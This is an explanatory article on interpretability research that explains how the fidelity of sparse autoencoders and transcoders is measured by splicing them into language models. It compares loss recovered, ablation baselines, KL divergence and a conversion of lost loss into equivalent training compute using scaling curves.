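# Measuring explanation fidelity in units of lost capability

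## What is being measured when an explanation replaces part of a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers design the training process, but training sets the network's weights (adjustable numbers, often billions of them), and nobody knows in advance what those weights will do together. Researchers study the trained network and propose explanations. Some explanations are written descriptions, such as that a unit responds to surnames or copies an earlier word. Others are small networks that are easier to read than the original and can run in its place.

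If an explanation can be run, researchers can test it directly by substituting it for the part of the model it explains and measuring how much worse the model becomes. The explanation's fidelity is how closely the altered model behaves like the original. Most measurements of fidelity have been made on language models.

### How a language model predicts, and how to score it

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

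Inside the model each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test subject, the list has 768 entries. The model's layers then modify it. A layer of a transformer, the standard design, has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, a layer does this to its input $h$ (leaving out a rescaling step):

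$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

The vector is therefore a running total of everything the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call this total the residual stream, and after the last layer the model turns it into probabilities. "Activations" are the numbers a network computes along the way, whether in the residual stream or inside one of the parts. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The additive design makes substitution easy. Each part reads from the stream and adds its output back, so an experimenter can change what one part adds while leaving the other parts alone.

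The surprise of a prediction, measured in nats, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The surprise is 0 if the model was certain and right, 0.69 if $p$ was one half, and 4.6 if $p$ was one in a hundred. Cross-entropy loss is the average surprise over a body of text, so lower is better.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens and the text so far were "The cat sat on the". Here are invented predictions from a model before and after an explanation replaces one of its parts:

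| Next token | Original model | With the explanation | Change in loss if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.34 |
| sofa | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.41 |
| roof | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.69 |

If the text continues with "mat", the loss rises from 0.36 to 0.69 nats, but if it continues with "sofa", the altered model does better than the original. A useful measurement therefore has to average over a lot of text.

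Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two columns of probabilities directly, without reference to what the text did next. For original probabilities $P$ and altered probabilities $Q$ it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

which comes to 0.085 nats here. This is the last column of the table averaged with the original model's own probabilities as weights. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of predictions are identical. So the rise in cross-entropy measures whether the model still predicts the text well, while KL measures whether it still predicts as it used to. The two can differ. If the explanation had merely swapped the probabilities of "sofa" and "roof", the loss on "mat" would not have moved, but the KL divergence would have been 0.07.

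### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A network's own neurons are hard to use as the units of an explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. This works only if few features are present at once. The features could then be recovered by looking for a large dictionary of directions such that every activation vector is roughly a sum of a few of them.

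A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, it turns an activation vector $x$ into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in two steps:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

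The encoder first computes one number for each dictionary entry, or latent, and the ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then multiplies each latent's number by that latent's direction and adds up the results. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total size of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Gao and colleagues' own version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents.

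Sparsity is the number of latents active on a token, usually averaged over many tokens and written L0. For example, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on GPT-2 small that started with 46,080 latents for the model's 768-number vectors. About 69 of those latents were active on a typical token. Researchers often rescale the reconstruction error so that 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as always guessing the average activation.

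Sparsity makes an explanation easier for a person to read, since they can hope to look through 69 labelled items but not 46,080. It also guards against trivial explanations, such as replacing the model with itself, which would reproduce its behaviour perfectly but explain nothing. Dictionary size matters for the same reason. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, by giving each activation vector its own latent. A fidelity figure therefore means little without knowing how many latents the explanation had and how many it used at a time.

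A transcoder has almost the same architecture as an SAE, but instead of learning to reproduce its own input, it learns to produce an MLP's output from that MLP's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the method because an SAE leaves the MLP itself unexplained. When an SAE is applied to an MLP's output, the original MLP still computes that output and the SAE only redescribes it, whereas a transcoder has to compute the output itself. A cross-layer transcoder, as defined in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), rebuilds each MLP's output from the latents of its own layer and all earlier ones.

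Transcoders have the harder job, so one would expect them to raise the model's loss more than SAEs do. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which accompanied a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reported this result when comparing transcoders with SAEs on the MLP output at equal L0. Dunefsky and colleagues had earlier found transcoders at least on par with SAEs in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Even at equal fidelity, a transcoder does more than an SAE, because it replaces the MLP's computation while the SAE only reconstructs the output.

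### The splicing test

Splicing means running the original model with an explanation's output substituted at one or more places. For a single place it goes like this:

1. Run the original model on held-out text, meaning text that played no part in training the explanation. Record the loss, and the activations at the chosen place.
2. Feed those activations to the explanation and compute its version. An SAE receives the vector that it must rebuild. A transcoder receives the MLP's input.
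3. Run the model again, and at the chosen place use the explanation's output instead of the original's.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, with their weights frozen, until they produce new predictions.
5. Subtract the original loss from the new one, or compute the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, and average over the text.

The rest of the model is frozen because layers that could retrain might learn to compensate for the explanation's errors, and the result would then describe a different model. Everything before the splice runs as it did originally, so with one splice, the whole change in the model's output comes from a single substitution. With several splices, the later explanations receive activations that the earlier ones have altered.

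GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.139 nats on the text that Braun and colleagues used. Splicing in the SAE with 69 active latents before layer 6 raised the loss by 0.145 nats. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next tokens fell by about 13.5%.

A rise in loss is hard to interpret in nats alone. Researchers therefore restate it as either the share of loss "recovered" relative to a deliberately damaged model, or the amount of training compute that would have produced an equally weak model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splicing an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the original compute.

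### Why reconstruction error is not enough

Measuring how well the explanation reproduces the activations takes less compute than splicing it into the model. But squared error weights every direction in activation space equally, even though some directions affect the rest of the model more than others.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (10, 0.5). The first has no effect on later layers, and the second determines whether the model predicts "mat" or "sofa". An explanation that returns (10, 0) has a squared error of 0.25 but loses the number that determines the prediction. One that returns (8, 0.5) has a squared error of 4, sixteen times as large, but leaves the prediction unchanged.

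The same thing happens with real activations, though less starkly. Braun and colleagues trained some SAEs conventionally, to reconstruct activations, and others "end to end", to minimise the KL divergence between the spliced model's predictions and the original's. A conventional SAE and an end-to-end one raised the loss by nearly the same amount (0.145 and 0.144 nats), but the conventional one needed 69 active latents per token and the end-to-end one fewer than 28. At equal L0, the end-to-end SAEs raised the loss by less than 45% as much. The end-to-end SAE did worse on reconstruction error, with activations in every later layer much further from the original's. The conventional SAE must have used many of its latents to represent things that matter little to the predictions.

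Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a similar split with a cruder kind of explanation. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the output. The pruned MLPs reconstructed the original output much less accurately than transcoders did, but preserved the model's predictions better. The comparison slightly favors the pruned MLPs, because their correction was trained partly on KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained only for reconstruction and sparsity. It still shows that an explanation can score better on one measure and worse on the other.

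Reconstruction error seems to be a fair guide to lost capability among SAEs built with the same recipe, but a poor one for comparing recipes. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the size of the SAE, reconstruction error tracked both KL divergence and the rise in loss along a clean power law. This relationship did not hold when they changed the number of active latents after training.

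*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites evidence that a linear function of the original activation predicts much of an SAE's error, both its size and its direction, so the error is not just random noise. An explanation may be leaving out the same kind of thing every time, and a reconstruction score does not show whether the model needed it.

### From lost performance to missing explanation

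Splicing an explanation into a model tests whether it captures what the model's later layers use. If it captured everything they use, the model's predictions would stay the same and the loss would not rise. A rise in loss therefore means that the explanation is missing something the model uses, and the size of the rise bounds how much the missing part contributed to predicting that text. This inference has gaps, and larger gaps make a fidelity figure less useful.

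Fidelity is how closely the model behaves like the original once the explanation is in place. An explanation is faithful if it also describes the computation the model actually uses, not just matches its outputs. Papers do not always distinguish the two terms, and Dunefsky and colleagues use both for the rise in loss after a splice.

The end-to-end SAEs show why the difference matters. They were trained to match predictions, and Braun and colleagues took the distorted activations in later layers as a sign that the spliced model may have been computing those predictions differently. When they added a penalty for such distortion, the later activations were close to those of a conventional SAE, with a slightly smaller rise in loss (0.125 nats) and about 37 active latents. Barez and colleagues treat this concern as an open problem for every explanation of this kind, because two networks can produce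 the same output with different internal algorithms, so a replacement may contain features and circuits that do not exist in the original.

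## What does "loss recovered" tell us?

Most papers turn the rise in loss after a splice into a percentage. They damage the model on purpose, usually by setting the activations at the splice to zero, and work out how much of that damage the explanation avoids. If $L_{\text{base}}$ is the loss of the deliberately damaged model (the ablation baseline), $L_{\text{splice}}$ the loss with the explanation in place and $L_{\text{orig}}$ the loss of the untouched model, then

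$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{splice}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

*Beyond Redundancy* (2025), which proposes an SAE made of several specialised experts, describes the measurement as three runs of the model over the same text, one for each loss. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, writes the score as $(H^* - H_0)/(H_{\text{orig}} - H_0)$, where $H_0$ is the loss after zeroing, $H^*$ the loss with the SAE and $H_{\text{orig}}$ the original loss. This reverses the sign of both differences, which leaves the score unchanged.

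A score of 1 means the spliced model predicts the text as well as the original. At 0 the explanation does as much harm as the ablation, and below 0 it does more. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, got some scores above 1 at the last attention layer of Google's Gemma-7B. Their text differed from the data Google had trained Gemma on, and at that layer they could lower the loss by replacing the activations with their average.

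Suppose the original model has a loss of 2 nats, the spliced model 3 and the zeroed model 13. The score is 10/11, or 91%, even though the spliced model's loss is a full nat higher than the original's. The typical probability given to the correct next token (the geometric mean) has fallen from 13.5% to 5%. The score is high because the zeroed model gives the correct token a typical probability of only about two in a million, and almost any explanation would score well against that baseline.

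### The baseline sets the score

Zero is only one possible baseline. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several:

- Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs (20,000 samples in that paper, with a separate average for each position in the text).
- Resample ablation replaces it with the activation from another input, drawn at random.
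- Optimal ablation replaces it with whichever constant does the least damage to the loss.

Replacing an activation with its mean removes only what is specific to the current input and keeps what the activation has in common across inputs. A resampled activation is realistic, but it carries information about the wrong text, so the model may confidently predict the continuation of a different document. Replacing the activation with zeros removes everything, and may also give the later layers an input unlike any they received in training.

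Here is the same splice, with a loss of 3 nats in a model whose original loss is 2, scored against three baselines. The baseline losses are invented.

| Baseline | Loss of the ablated model | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 13 | 91% |
| Resampled | 10 | 88% |
| Mean | 7 | 80% |

Optimal ablation would give a score no higher than mean ablation would, because it uses the constant that minimizes the model's loss.

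In a real case from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, an SAE trained on the output of an MLP in layer 6 of Gemma-7B had an average of 0.2 active latents per token. It therefore had no active latents on at least four tokens in five, and its output on those tokens was a constant. It still scored 42%, because that constant was a better substitute than zeros. Against a mean baseline, an SAE like this would score close to 0, which is one reason they consider the mean better justified. If we use the loss with this nearly empty SAE as a rough stand-in for the mean baseline, the score of another SAE at the same site, with 17 active latents, drops from 75% to 57%.

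### Why the residual stream scores so high

An MLP or attention layer makes only one of dozens of contributions to the residual stream. Zeroing the whole stream therefore increases the loss much more than zeroing one layer's output, and the score divides by that increase.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the losses that show how large the difference is. The table gives the rise in Gemma-7B's loss, in nats, from its original 2.54 when they zeroed each site. The figure in brackets is the score that a splice would get at that site if it added 0.1 nats to the loss.

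| Layer | MLP output | Attention output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.23 (57%) | 0.19 (46%) | 13.6 (99.3%) |
| 13 | 0.05 (−121%) | 0.01 (−614%) | 27.8 (99.6%) |
| 20 | 0.15 (31%) | 0.03 (−233%) | 17.0 (99.4%) |
| 27 | 23.6 (99.6%) | 0.54 (81%) | 9.9 (99.0%) |

The same damage can give a loss-recovered score anywhere from 99.6% to far below zero, depending on the layer as well as the type of site. For example, zeroing the MLP in layer 27 is about as destructive as zeroing the residual stream elsewhere.

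Some of these baselines have a higher loss than uniform guessing. Gemma-7B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would produce a loss of ln 256,000, about 12.45 nats. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 27, the last one, gives almost exactly this loss. Zeroing it at layer 13 gives 30.4 nats, so the damaged model must be putting most of its probability on wrong tokens. At layer 13, an explanation that only got the model back to uniform guessing would "recover" 64% of the loss.

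At layer 13, for example, an SAE on the residual stream added 0.90 nats to the loss and scored 96.8% on loss recovered, while one on the MLP output added only 0.03 nats and scored 32.8%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that the raw rise in loss may be more informative, because it is comparable across sites in the same model. *Gemma Scope*, a later release from many of the same researchers, used the raw rise as its main measure of fidelity.

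The MLP's low score is still informative. Deleting that MLP adds only 0.045 nats of loss, so a rise of 0.03 means that the SAE preserved about a third of the MLP's small contribution. The raw rise measures the harm to the model, while loss recovered measures how much of one part's contribution survived. Interpreting loss recovered this way makes sense for a single MLP, which zero ablation at least roughly removes, but much less sense for the whole residual stream.

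Reconstruction scores can mislead in a similar way. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few enormous activation values put most of the variance along a single direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The SAEs reproduce that direction easily, and because it accounts for most of the total variance, errors elsewhere barely lower the score.

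Delisle and Tan report the raw rise in loss, which they call splice cost. When they removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, splice cost fell by up to 44%. A 44% reduction would raise a loss-recovered score of 98% only to 98.9%.

### One name, several formulas

A reader who knows all this still has to find out which formula a paper used. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, reports a figure called $CE_{rec}$ that involves no ablation:

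$$CE_{rec} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{splice}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{orig}}} = 2 - \frac{L_{\text{splice}}}{L_{\text{orig}}}$$

On this formula, a score of 0 means the loss has doubled. The splice that raised the loss from 2 to 3 nats scores 50%, compared with 91% on the zero baseline. According to the log, readers should convert its figures before comparing them with those of other papers.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) uses the zero-baseline formula under almost the same name, "CE-loss recovered". But the paper's headline figure of 84% is a compressed SAE's score divided by the full-size version's score. The compressed SAE has 293 times fewer learned values in its decoder. If the full-size SAE had scored 95%, the compressed one would have scored about 80%.

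Loss recovered also depends on the text used, even when the formula is the same. Karvonen and colleagues measured it on 128-token stretches of web text and excluded the special tokens that mark the beginning, end and padding of a text. Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave Gemma-7B 1,024 tokens at a time. A model with more context usually predicts better, so these choices can change all three losses. Readers can make the conversion themselves if a paper reports the three losses and how the model was ablated, but not from a percentage alone.

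### Would GPT-2 "recover" most of GPT-4?

Leo Gao of OpenAI made the best-known objection to the zero baseline in a 2024 comment on *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the forum post that announced Rajamanoharan and colleagues' work. He wrote that GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss on this measure, yet it obviously explains only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can do.

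In the earlier example, the strong model has a loss of 2 nats and a zeroed loss of 13. If the spliced loss were 3.139 nats, which is GPT-2 small's loss in the end-to-end SAE experiments, the score would be 89.6%. This comparison is loose because the strong model is invented and real models split text into tokens differently, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Most of the gap in loss between the zeroed model and the strong one comes from things that any working language model has learned, such as which words are common and what grammar allows. An explanation can therefore score 90% and still lose everything that separates a strong model from a weak one.

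Gao and colleagues soon provided a real example. Their splice scored 98.2% loss recovered on the zero baseline, but they estimated that it reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

Two of the authors replied to Gao's comment, and neither defended zero ablation as a good baseline. Neel Nanda called it "pretty sketchy" and said he preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream. But he thought the choice made no difference to their paper, which compared two kinds of SAE, and he was right. If the model, site and text are fixed, so are $L_{\text{base}}$ and $L_{\text{orig}}$, and loss recovered is a linear function of the spliced loss. Changing the baseline rescales the scores, but the SAE with the lower spliced loss always scores higher.

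That defence holds for rankings, but not for the apparent size of a difference. Two Gemma-7B SAEs on the layer 13 residual stream scored 96.8% and 98.7%, which look nearly equal, but the first added 0.90 nats of loss and the second 0.36. The defence also fails when scores are averaged over several sites, because each added nat then lowers the average far more at a site where ablation does little harm than at one where it does a lot. Suppose one method adds 0.03 nats at the layer 13 MLP and 0.36 at the residual stream, and another adds 0.02 and 0.90. The second method adds more than twice as much loss in total, but its average score is higher, at 76% against 66%.

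Arthur Conmy gave practical reasons for using the zero baseline. It allowed comparison with Anthropic's earlier work, and it was easier to explain than a mean, which requires specifying the text used to compute it. He also objected to Gao's alternative, equivalent training compute, because it requires data on smaller language models and so takes much more work to calculate. Gao answered that smaller models take little compute compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them. Conmy's argument seems good enough for someone comparing dozens of SAEs on one model, but it does not help anyone who wants to know how much of the model an explanation has captured.

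Recent papers continue the practice. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports a loss score normalised against an ablated model, and *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the increase in loss from splicing with the increase from deleting the activation. *ProtSAE* (2025) applies the zero-ablation formula to models of protein sequences. Proteins are built from about 20 kinds of amino acid, so blind guessing gives a loss of only about 3 nats, and a percentage point may represent a much smaller change in loss than it does in a language model. *Beyond Redundancy*, *SAEBench* and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* also use the zero baseline. *Beyond Redundancy* calls the score a measure of "faithfulness", though the score measures only fidelity.

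### Raw nats and KL have no common scale either

Dropping the baseline solves the problem of comparing sites within one model. It doesn't solve the problem of comparing models.

Suppose one splice raises a weak model's loss from 4.5 to 5.0 nats, and another raises a strong model's loss from 1.5 to 2.0. Loss rises by half a nat in both cases, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 39%. But a language model needs little training to improve by half a nat when its loss is high, while the same improvement at low loss can separate one generation of models from the next. The second splice has therefore probably undone much more of its model's training.

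Loss recovered ranks these two models in the wrong order. If zeroing gives both a loss of 13 nats, the strong model scores 95.7% and the weak one 94.1%, because zeroing raises the strong model's loss by more. The $CE_{rec}$ formula in *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* does put them in the right order, at 67% and 89%. But there is no particular reason why a ratio of losses should track what a model can do, and according to the log, differences in the original loss can affect comparisons between models. A nat per token is also not quite the same unit for models with different tokenizers, because a model that splits text into longer tokens has more to predict at each step.

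KL divergence is also averaged over tokens, which hides rare abilities. If an ability matters on one token in a thousand, and losing it adds 5 nats of KL on those tokens, the average rises by only 0.005 nats. A strong model presumably has many more such abilities than a weak one, so the same KL could mean a small loss in GPT-2 and a large one in GPT-4. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* also normalises KL against an ablated model. This gives a percentage, but it brings back the problem of choosing a baseline and still does not show how much training the lost performance corresponds to.

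## How is a rise in loss converted into training compute?

Training a model with more compute lowers its loss, so the rise in loss caused by a splice can be expressed as an equivalent reduction in training compute. Leo Gao proposed this measure in the 2024 forum exchange about the zero baseline and called it the "compute efficiency hit". If an ordinary model could reach the spliced model's loss with a tenth of the original model's training compute, the spliced model's equivalent training compute is 10% of the original's.

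Arthur Conmy worried about the cost, which Gao thought manageable. He also worried that the figure would not transfer between sites, because a splice raises the loss much more in the residual stream than at an attention layer. Gao answered that every measure based on reconstruction has this problem, because some parts of a model carry more important information than others. Conmy then withdrew the point, since anyone could rescale the figure into a "compute efficiency recovered". For example, if a model performs like one trained with 40% of the compute when a layer is deleted, and like one trained with 70% when an explanation is spliced in instead, the explanation has recovered half of the lost compute. But rescaling again requires an ablation baseline, and people disagree about which one to use.

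Neel Nanda liked the idea but thought it would be hard to get the scaling laws precise enough. His objection has proved the strongest, because small changes in the fitted curve can halve or double the compute estimate.

### Scaling curves

A scaling curve is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into training it. Researchers train many models of different sizes and fit the formula to the results. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did this with more than 400 language models, which had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). Their formula is

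$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly, however much they have read. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training. Together these two terms make up the reducible loss. Researchers call this the Chinchilla curve, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test its predictions.

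Training takes about $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. The loss is lowest where $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. At this compute-optimal split, both terms shrink at the same rate as the budget grows, which leaves a simpler curve:

$$L(C) = E + kC^{-a}, \qquad a = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The published Chinchilla constants are rounded. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024, *Chinchilla Scaling*) found more precise values in comments in the Chinchilla paper's source files: $E = 1.6934$, $\alpha = 0.3392$ and $\beta = 0.2849$. Pearce and Song (2024, *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*) calculate from these that $a$ is 0.155. With that exponent, each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining reducible loss.

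### From loss to compute

Suppose the original model used compute $C_{\text{orig}}$ and lies on the curve. Let $C_{\text{eq}}$ be the compute at which the same curve reaches the spliced model's loss. Then

$$L_{\text{orig}} - E = k\,C_{\text{orig}}^{-a}, \qquad L_{\text{splice}} - E = k\,C_{\text{eq}}^{-a}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes $k$, and solving for the ratio of the two amounts of compute gives

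$$\frac{C_{\text{eq}}}{C_{\text{orig}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{orig}} - E}{L_{\text{splice}} - E}\right)^{1/a}$$

A hypothetical model has a loss of 2.00 nats, and a splice raises it to 2.13. With the Chinchilla constants, the reducible loss rises from 0.307 to 0.437 nats, and $0.307/0.437$ is about 0.702. Since $1/a$ is about 6.5, the equivalent compute is $0.702^{6.5}$, or about 10% of the original. The curve reaches a loss of 2.00 at $7.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations and 2.13 at $8.0 \times 10^{21}$.

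The next table compares this figure with loss recovered, using a zeroed model with a loss of 13 nats as the baseline.

| Spliced loss | Rise in loss | Loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 0.01 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 2.05 | 0.05 | 99.5% | 38% |
| 2.13 | 0.13 | 98.8% | 10% |
| 3.00 | 1.00 | 91% | 0.009% |

The two percentages differ so much because loss recovered compares the rise in loss with the 11 nats between the original model and a broken one, while the conversion compares it with the 0.307 nats that more training could still remove. The conversion then raises the result to a high power. At a loss of 2.00, a rise of even a hundredth of a nat is equivalent to losing about a fifth of the training compute.

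Converting to compute also makes it possible to compare models of different strength, which raw nats do not. On the Chinchilla curve, a splice that raises a weak model's loss from 4.5 to 5.0 nats makes it equivalent to a model trained with 35% of its compute. For a stronger model, the same half-nat rise from 2.0 to 2.5 leaves the equivalent of 0.2%. Within a single model, equivalent compute ranks explanations exactly as the raw rise in loss does, so the conversion isn't needed to decide which of two SAEs is better.

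### Building the reference curve

Applying the Chinchilla constants to some other model, as in these examples, is fine for illustration but not for measurement. A real measurement needs a curve for the model under study:

1. Assemble a family of reference models: ordinary language models of different sizes, with the same architecture, tokenizer, training data and training methods as the original.
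2. Measure the loss of every reference model, the original and the spliced model on the same held-out text, with the same context length.
3. Fit $E$, $k$ and $a$ to the reference models' compute and loss.
4. Put the original and spliced losses into the formula.
5. Repeat the fit many times on random resamples of the reference models, and report the range of answers.

*Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a paper on the difficulties of estimating scaling laws, describes the usual way to do the third step. A program searches for the constants that minimise the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. It scores the gaps with a Huber loss, which penalises large misses less than squared error would, so that a few odd training runs cannot dominate the fit. A single search can get stuck on poor constants, so for the curve in $N$ and $D$, researchers run the search from each of 4,500 combinations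 of starting values and keep the best result.

The fifth step follows Besiroglu and colleagues, who drew 4,000 resamples of their 240 training runs. Recalculating the equivalent compute for each resample is better than varying the constants one at a time, because errors in the floor and the exponent partly cancel.

A mismatch in tokenizers can ruin the comparison. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, but one model's tokenizer splits it into 5% fewer tokens. That model's total loss on the text is the same but is divided among fewer tokens, so its loss per token is 2.105 nats instead of 2.00. On the Chinchilla curve, this would look like an 85% reduction in training compute. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes this error.

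All the models should also be base models, which have finished pretraining on text and had no further training. Companies usually then train a model with reinforcement learning, for instance to write code or be helpful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage, so compute spent on reinforcement learning cannot be placed on the curve. The second stage may also raise a model's loss on ordinary text, and that increase would be unrelated to the quality of an explanation.

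Large developers often already have a suitable family of models. Gao and colleagues, for example, used a series of models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. Someone studying an open model may find only two or three related models, too few to fit three constants reliably, and would have to train more.

*Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) describes how to get a usable curve from fewer runs by using a statistical model to predict the results of runs not yet done. The researchers use these predictions to choose the next run and to fill gaps in the fit. The paper notes that the full curve in $N$ and $D$ is harder to recover than $L(C)$, because it requires the best achievable loss at many combinations of size and data. Equivalent training compute needs only $L(C)$, so Conmy's objection about cost is weaker here than for a measure that needs the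 full curve.

### How much depends on the floor

Nobody has trained a model down to the loss floor $E$, so researchers estimate it by extending the fitted curve far beyond the largest model on it. The conversion to compute depends heavily on this estimate.

Besiroglu and colleagues tried to reproduce the Chinchilla fit and got different constants. They did not have the original data, so they recovered data for 240 training runs from a chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. Their refit gave a loss floor of 1.8172 instead of 1.6934, and exponents that make $a$ about 0.178.

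In the worked example, the refit lowers the equivalent compute from 10% to 5%. The higher floor alone would have lowered it to 3%, and the steeper exponent alone would have raised it to 14%.

The refit is probably the better estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their search had stopped too early because they averaged the errors over training runs instead of summing them. The refitted curve also implies that the best models have about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio they used for Chinchilla itself, whereas their own constants imply about 70. But the refit's floor has a standard error of 0.03 nats, and moving the floor up or down by that much, with the exponent fixed, changes the answer from 5% to 3% or 7%.

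Other published curves spread the answer further. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a curve with no floor at all, and Pearce and Song identify the missing floor as one reason why its exponent is so small. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the Chinchilla formula to a different collection of web text, called C4. Here is the same rise from 2.00 to 2.13 nats on each curve:

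| Curve | Floor $E$ | Exponent $a$ | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | none | 0.057 | 33% |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 1.693 | 0.155 | 10% |
| Epoch AI refit, 2024 | 1.817 | 0.178 | 5% |
| Chinchilla formula on C4, 2023 | 1.869 | 0.176 | 2% |

The four estimates measure different quantities. Some texts are harder to predict than others, so each collection has its own lowest achievable loss, and a loss of 2.00 on C4 doesn't indicate the same performance as a loss of 2.00 on another collection. The table still shows how someone could go wrong by using a published curve because it was convenient.

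Even the rule for counting parameters can affect the conversion. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found three ways to read the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper. The counts differed by up to 15%, but the choice made no meaningful difference to the fit. When they shifted every model's parameter count by the same amount, up to about 40 million in either direction, the fitted floor ranged from 1.565 to 1.897, and the exponent $\alpha$ also changed. If $\beta$ stays at the Epoch AI value, the result of the worked example ranges from 13% to 2%. This kind of error could arise if one researcher counted the weights that turn tokens into vectors and another left them out.

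Most of this problem disappears if the family includes reference models slightly better and slightly worse than the spliced model. The answer must then lie between their amounts of compute, whatever the floor is. Suppose a reference model with 5% of the original's compute has a loss of 2.18 nats, and one with 20% has a loss of 2.09. A straight line between them, with compute on a logarithmic scale, puts a loss of 2.13 at about 11%, close to the 10% from the Chinchilla formula.

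Extrapolating from much smaller models is riskier. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula matched the original training runs well when fitted to all of them. When the researchers fitted it only to the lower-compute runs to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute, it was much less accurate, and the errors grew with the gap in compute.

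The problem gets worse as models improve. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that with enough compute, the floor makes up nearly all of the predicted loss, so the curve no longer helps to distinguish between ways of training. The conversion fails for the same reason. On the Chinchilla curve, a model with a loss of 1.80 would keep 0.6% of its compute after a rise of 0.13 nats. On the Epoch AI curve, the calculation is impossible because 1.80 is below the floor.

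### Parameters, data and checkpoints

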